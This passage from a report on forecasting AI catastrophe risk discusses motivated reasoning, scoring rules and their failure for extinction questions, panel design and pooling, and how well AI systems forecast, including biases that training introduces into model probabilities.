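Both commitments pass the predictable-updating test. The optimist's average is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%, and the pessimist's is 0.7 × 56% + 0.3 × 36% = 50%. If other important evidence appears before 2030, either forecaster can depart from the committed figures, but should write down why before knowing the result.

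### Stating the other side's case

A forecaster can also write out an opponent's argument and ask the opponent whether it is accurate. If the opponent says no, the forecaster has been rejecting an argument they don't understand. An accurate summary rules out that explanation for the disagreement, though motive might still explain it. The exercise is unlikely to produce agreement, since the sceptics and concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration understood each other well and barely changed their forecasts.

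Writing the opponent's case may make it seem more convincing than it is, since the tournament debaters came to believe their assigned side after preparing its case for 15 minutes. This could offset a bias towards one's own side, but it could also introduce a new error.

People sometimes recommend that forecasters explain their own views step by step. A pessimist would explain how AI could kill everyone, and an optimist how companies would keep control of it. In 2013 Fernbach and colleagues reported that explaining how policies work made people's political views less extreme. But *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes replications with 306, 405 and 343 people that did not find the key effects. Explaining a view may still reveal gaps in it, but forecasters shouldn't expect it to make their estimates more moderate.

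### Noticing bias only in other people

Learning about biases can give people new ways to dismiss their opponents without making them more careful themselves, because being able to recognise a bias is different from being able to avoid it. In Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment, people who watched the video improved more at recognising biases than people who played the game. The viewers' average test score rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while the players' rose from 36 to 59. Yet the players' own biases fell by more than twice as much.

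Heerma van Voss and colleagues found that risk analysts and students both thought they were less biased than the average person, even after training. Their estimates of their own bias had no detectable relationship with their actual confirmation bias, so an expert who feels objective has little reason to conclude that they are. But training can reduce this overconfidence. A training game tested by Morewedge and colleagues made people less likely to think they were unusually unbiased, and most of this effect remained after eight weeks.

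Valentine's post shows how tempting it is to explain other people's beliefs. It suggests that some pessimists may be expressing the pain of very early childhood trauma through their fears about AI, though Valentine admits that this would be hard to disprove. A pessimist could just as easily claim that optimists learned as children to ignore danger. Neither explanation is useful without evidence that people with such childhoods give different estimates of the risk.

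Forecasters can guard against a double standard by checking themselves for any bias they suspect in others. A safety researcher who suspects that owning shares has lowered an engineer's p(doom) by five points should also write down how far their own salary and friendships might have raised theirs. The engineer should do the same before accusing the researcher of alarmism.

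## How panels and scoring can reduce motivated forecasts

Forecasters can correct only the biases they suspect they have. A panel's organisers can also reduce unsuspected biases by choosing whom to ask, what to reward and how to combine the answers.

### Rewarding an honest number

Most forecasting tournaments use a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report their true credence. The best-known is the squared-error rule behind the Brier score. Someone who reports *g* gets a penalty of (1 − *g*)² if the event happens and *g*² if it doesn't. If their credence is *p*, their expected penalty is

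*p*(1 − *g*)² + (1 − *p*)*g*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*g* − *p*)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *g* = *p*. With a credence of 10%, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.09. Reporting 2% raises it to 0.0964, and reporting 30% raises it to 0.13.

The scoring rule penalizes dishonesty only slightly. If a penalty of 1 means losing $1,000, an engineer who believes the risk is 10% but reports 2% loses an extra $6.40 on average. That loss is unlikely to outweigh a large shareholding or the good opinion of colleagues.

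Proper scoring also mainly discourages strategic reporting, in which forecasters give probabilities they don't believe. Someone whose hopes have lowered their credence in catastrophe to 2% will honestly report 2%. A reward may make them think harder, but in the experiments with striped patches, larger rewards for accuracy did not reduce wishful thinking.

### Why the reward fails for extinction

If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to collect a reward or suffer a penalty. A forecaster who cares only about the score can therefore ignore that outcome and minimise the expected penalty if people survive, (1 − *p*)*g*², where *p* is the forecaster's actual probability of extinction and *g* is the one they report. This is smallest when *g* = 0, so the forecaster does best to report 0% whether they think extinction is 1% or 90% likely.

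Lesser catastrophes cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and that, if it does, they have only an even chance of being alive and paid afterwards. The earlier formula for weighted errors, with *k* = ½, gives a best report of about 5%.

Prediction markets have the same flaw. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless because no one would be alive to collect, so its price would be close to zero even if every trader thought extinction was likely.

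A bet can avoid this if the pessimist gets the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. But such bets reveal little about anyone's exact credence. Suppose a pessimist receives $100 now, owes $200 in ten years if people survive, and can earn 5% interest a year. The $100 will grow to $163, so the bet is worth taking if they put the chance of extinction above about 19%, though someone who needs cash might take it even if they put the chance at 1%.

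### When early rewards inflate a forecast

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, describe a distortion in the opposite direction on questions about whether something will happen by a deadline. The answer to such a question can become "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. If organisers pay as soon as they know the answer, forecasters who favoured "yes" may be paid early, while those who favoured "no" always have to wait. Forecasters who prefer early rewards therefore gain by overstating the chance that the event will happen.

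Under the squared-error rule, the best report is

*g* = (*p* + *er*)/(1 + *er*),

where *p* is the forecaster's credence that the event will happen at all, *e* is their credence that it will happen early, and *r* is the extra value they place on an early reward. In Hoga and Lehmann's example, Alice leads Bob by one match to nil in a best-of-three series. If the players are evenly matched, Alice has a 75% chance of winning the series, including a 50% chance of winning it in the next match. A forecaster who values a reward after that match 20% more than one after the last match does best to report 0.85/1.1, or 77%.

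The effect can be larger over longer periods. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people by 2040, including a 10% chance of one by 2030. If they value a reward in 2030 twice as much as one in 2040, their best report is 0.3/1.1, or about 27%. An impatient forecaster may therefore overstate the risk of a disaster that most people would survive while understating the risk of extinction.

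Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect on Metaculus, a forecasting website where people compete mostly for reputation. They compared 775 questions about events with fixed dates, such as elections, with 798 about events that could happen early but could not be ruled out early. When 202 forecasters who had answered enough questions of both kinds gave an event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time if its date was fixed, but only 17.1% if it could happen early. After adjustments for topic and differences between forecasters, events that happened 70% of the time had received forecasts of about 70% if their dates were fixed and 79% if they could happen early.

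Hoga and Lehmann point out that forecasts tended to be too low when a question asked whether an event would *not* happen, as their theory of impatience predicts. But impatience may not be the cause, because people who expect the world to change faster than it does would make the same errors. An experiment that assigned payment dates at random could separate the two explanations.

Pundits have a similar incentive even without formal scoring. Someone who predicts that AI will cause a disaster or cure cancer by 2030 could look brilliant as early as next year if it happens, while someone who predicts neither has to wait until 2030. Pessimists and enthusiasts therefore have a reason to give early dates.

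Hoga and Lehmann think the simplest solution is usually to pay nobody before a fixed date. This removes the advantage of an early "yes", but it doesn't help with forecasts of extinction, and few adults would work hard today for a reward in 2100.

### Predicting another group's forecast

In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, a method that scores forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters and keep them apart. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to work carefully, their best guess at its median should be their own best estimate of the truth.

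Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would soon have answers, and forecasters were about as accurate as they were under a proper scoring rule. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Nobody could fully check these estimates, because each policy's effect depends on what would have happened without it. The first result is encouraging, but research probably helps more with short-range questions than with estimating p(doom).

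Forecasters of AI catastrophe may also find it easier to agree on a famous number than on the truth. Someone who privately believes 1% or 60% might expect the other group to have heard Hinton's estimate of 10–20%, and could earn more by reporting 15%.

Reciprocal scoring can also reward a shared bias. Suppose the evidence warrants 10%, but hope has lowered everyone's credence to 4%. A forecaster who notices the error will earn less by reporting 10% than by reporting 4%.

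Experts can be wrong about their colleagues' opinions too. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), 67 people estimated the chance that someone would create a computer system capable of subjective experience by 2040. They also predicted the median answer in their own field and could earn more for accurate predictions.

| Field | People | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
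|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI experts greatly overestimated their colleagues' scepticism. Caviola and Saad suggest that social pressure may discourage people from saying they expect such systems soon, or that the survey may have attracted unusually confident people. Organisers who paid the AI experts only for matching their colleagues' answers, and published the result as a forecast, would have reported roughly 32% for a group whose median belief was 50%. AI experts could misjudge each other's p(doom) in the same way, though this question was not about catastrophe.

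Professional organisers can confuse a forecast of people's opinions with a forecast of events. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it should have answered 23%. An expert who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would might have answered 23%, the average, or 0%, the most likely result. The institute corrected its wording in November 2025 after readers pointed out the error.

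### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In 2004 Drazen Prelec published a scoring method called the "Bayesian truth serum". Each panelist answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. Panelists earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that proves more common than the panel predicted.

Suppose the members of a panel each say whether the chance of AI catastrophe is above 10%. They typically predict that 25% of the panel will say yes, but 40% do. Each person who said yes scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47 points, and each person who said no scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22 points.

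Honest answers have higher expected scores because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the chance is above 10% will expect more panelists to share that view than a doubter would. They should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the panel predicts. The proof assumes a large panel whose members had the same prior before they saw different evidence. AI experts often have different priors, so the guarantee may not hold for them.

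The best-known test was a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices, which Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec reported in 2012. They told some respondents that the size of a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by Prelec's method. In this group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. People rarely have a reason to confess falsely, so the method probably made them more honest.

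However, the psychologists knew what they had done, whereas nobody knows the true chance of an AI catastrophe. The truth serum could help a company's employees say what they really think, but it can't correct a motivated belief.

### Scoring people on the cruxes

Organisers can use proper scoring for questions that will be resolved soon, so they could score people on cruxes instead of extinction. For example, the earlier optimist at 2% and pessimist at 50% gave a 20% and a 70% chance that testers would report an AI system with dangerous abilities by 2030.

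An onlooker who trusts both equally might start at their average, 26%. The pessimist thought the report 3.5 times as likely as the optimist did, so if it appears, the onlooker should give the pessimist 78% of the weight. The two promised to move to 6% and 56% in that case, which gives a weighted average of about 45%. If no report appears, the optimist gets 73% of the weight, and the weighted average of their new estimates, 1% and 36%, is about 11%. The crux matters so much to the onlooker because it changes the two estimates and also how much to trust each person.

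This calculation probably gives the winner too much credit, because participants' short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk. The promised estimates are also unscored, so motive could affect them as easily as it affects any p(doom). Testers could publish such a report at any time before 2030, so organisers should delay all payments until 2030 to avoid rewarding impatience.

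Organisers also need questions that will still be informative at the deadline. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. A question about a benchmark score in 2030 may therefore reveal little about which camp understands AI better.

### Choosing the panel

Scoring rules cannot make up for recruiting only optimists or only pessimists. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their survey probably over-represents people who consider digital minds plausible or important. To avoid this, organisers could decide in advance how many optimists and pessimists to invite, then report how many of each took part.

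Balancing a panel by profession may not be enough to give it different points of view. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on its long-running panel, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. These questions were about AI's progress and use, not catastrophe.

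Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is difficult when AI companies employ many of the people who know most about AI. Sarma and colleagues themselves used language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of the first draft of their report, although human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

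Organisers should also ask panellists to disclose their shares, employers and sources of funding. But disclosure alone can backfire. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high exaggerated more if they had to disclose this, and the people they advised didn't discount their advice enough. Disclosure is more useful if organisers use it to compare the estimates of similar people with and without such interests.

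Panellists should give their first estimates privately. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students answered factual questions several times. When they could see other people's answers, their answers became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. Anonymity also makes it easier for a safety researcher to put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, or for an employee of an AI company to put it at 50%. The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, keeps answers anonymous over several rounds while showing panellists the group's results and reasons.

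Background material should leave out earlier estimates, which can act as anchors. To describe the arguments fairly, organisers could ask optimists and pessimists to write their own cases, then show panellists the two cases in random order. If panellists who read the pessimists' case first give higher estimates of risk, the material is influencing their answers.

### Combining the answers

Pooling many forecasts removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If 100 panellists make unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their average will typically be wrong by about two points. But if hope has also lowered everyone's estimate by six points, the average will stay about six points too low no matter how many people join.

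Opposite biases can cancel out. If hope lowers half of a panel's estimates by six points and dread raises the other half by six, the average doesn't change. If 70 members are hopeful and 30 are fearful, the average is 2.4 points too low. A panel with both camps is therefore safer than a panel with only one, but equal numbers cancel the biases only if the biases are equally strong.

The method of pooling matters most when a panel is divided. If 51 people say 2% and 49 say 40%, the median is 2% and the mean is about 21%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives about 10%. If two people switch from 2% to 40%, the median jumps to 40%. Organisers could choose whichever method gave a convenient result, so they should announce the method before collecting forecasts and publish the full range of forecasts.

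### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems own no shares and have no careers to protect, and they can answer the same question in many different wordings. On ordinary questions, they now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten leading AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals on Metaculus. A score below zero means the professionals did better.

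| Tournament | AI team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The differences in 2026 were small enough to be chance, though four of the professionals beat every individual AI system that summer. Pooling helped the AI systems only up to a point. In the spring, according to Metaculus, the top system scored −4.51 alone, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 systems scored −12.08. Pooling evidently doesn't always cancel out the errors of weaker forecasters.

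The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own benchmark. But the superforecasters last answered the benchmark's questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments, an approach that Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had already criticised. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a motive to play down their rivals, but the institute concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

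Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by 11 August no forecaster with enough results to judge, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. An AI system could therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the price, but no market offers a useful price for extinction.

AI systems have been weaker at conditional questions, the kind that matter most for a p(doom). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on questions such as how an election result would affect the stock market. The Forecasting Research Institute is now studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay after changing a single decision.

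AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. It solved one in September. Combining the human and AI forecasts would not have removed this error, because both were too low.

People may also ignore accurate AI forecasts that they dislike. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI systems about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, a goal his movement had put much of its money and energy into. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably too unusual for them, then admitted that he had rejected their advice the first time it seriously challenged his worldview. He may be right about the question, but his reaction shows that using an impartial forecaster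 doesn't remove the audience's bias.

### Whether AI forecasters are too hopeful

Training can give an AI system a bias even if the system has no motive. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 language models about 60 invented situations, such as whether a student would pass an exam. Each model estimated the chance of success, *s*, and separately the chance of failure, *f*. The benchmark then gives the model a score of

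*s* − (100 − *f*).

Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its average score is positive and pessimistic if that score is negative. Fourteen models were optimistic, with scores from 4.2 to 16.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic, at −5.1 and −7.7.

These labels are misleading. The formula simplifies to *s* + *f* − 100, which stays the same if success and failure are swapped. A model scores +10 whether it gives success 65% and failure 45% or the reverse. A model that always gives success 90% and failure 10% scores zero, even if that is far too optimistic. The scores therefore show that most of the models gave probabilities that add up to more than 100%, not that they were optimistic.

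The inconsistency in the study arose only when the models had to make a judgement, as they would for AI catastrophe. When a description stated the probability, the models repeated it. Cho and Koshiyama also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. This training lowered the score in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models. A developer's training choices can therefore change a model's probabilities, perhaps unintentionally. Organisers can catch some of these errors by asking each model for both the chance of a catastrophe and the chance that none will happen, but a consistent model may still be biased.

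*Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes more direct evidence of hopefulness in language models. A study in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* found that models such as GPT-4 expressed more positive attitudes towards human-level AI than people did. GPT-4 is now old, and a positive attitude is different from a low p(doom). The models in Kauk's study typically put the risk at about 10%, higher than the 5% median in the largest survey of AI researchers.

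Chatbots could bias a panel even if every panellist is human. If many experts consult the same few models, their estimates may share the models' errors, and their agreement may look independent when it isn't. Organisers could ask panellists to record estimates before and after consulting any AI system, which would show how much the models changed their estimates.
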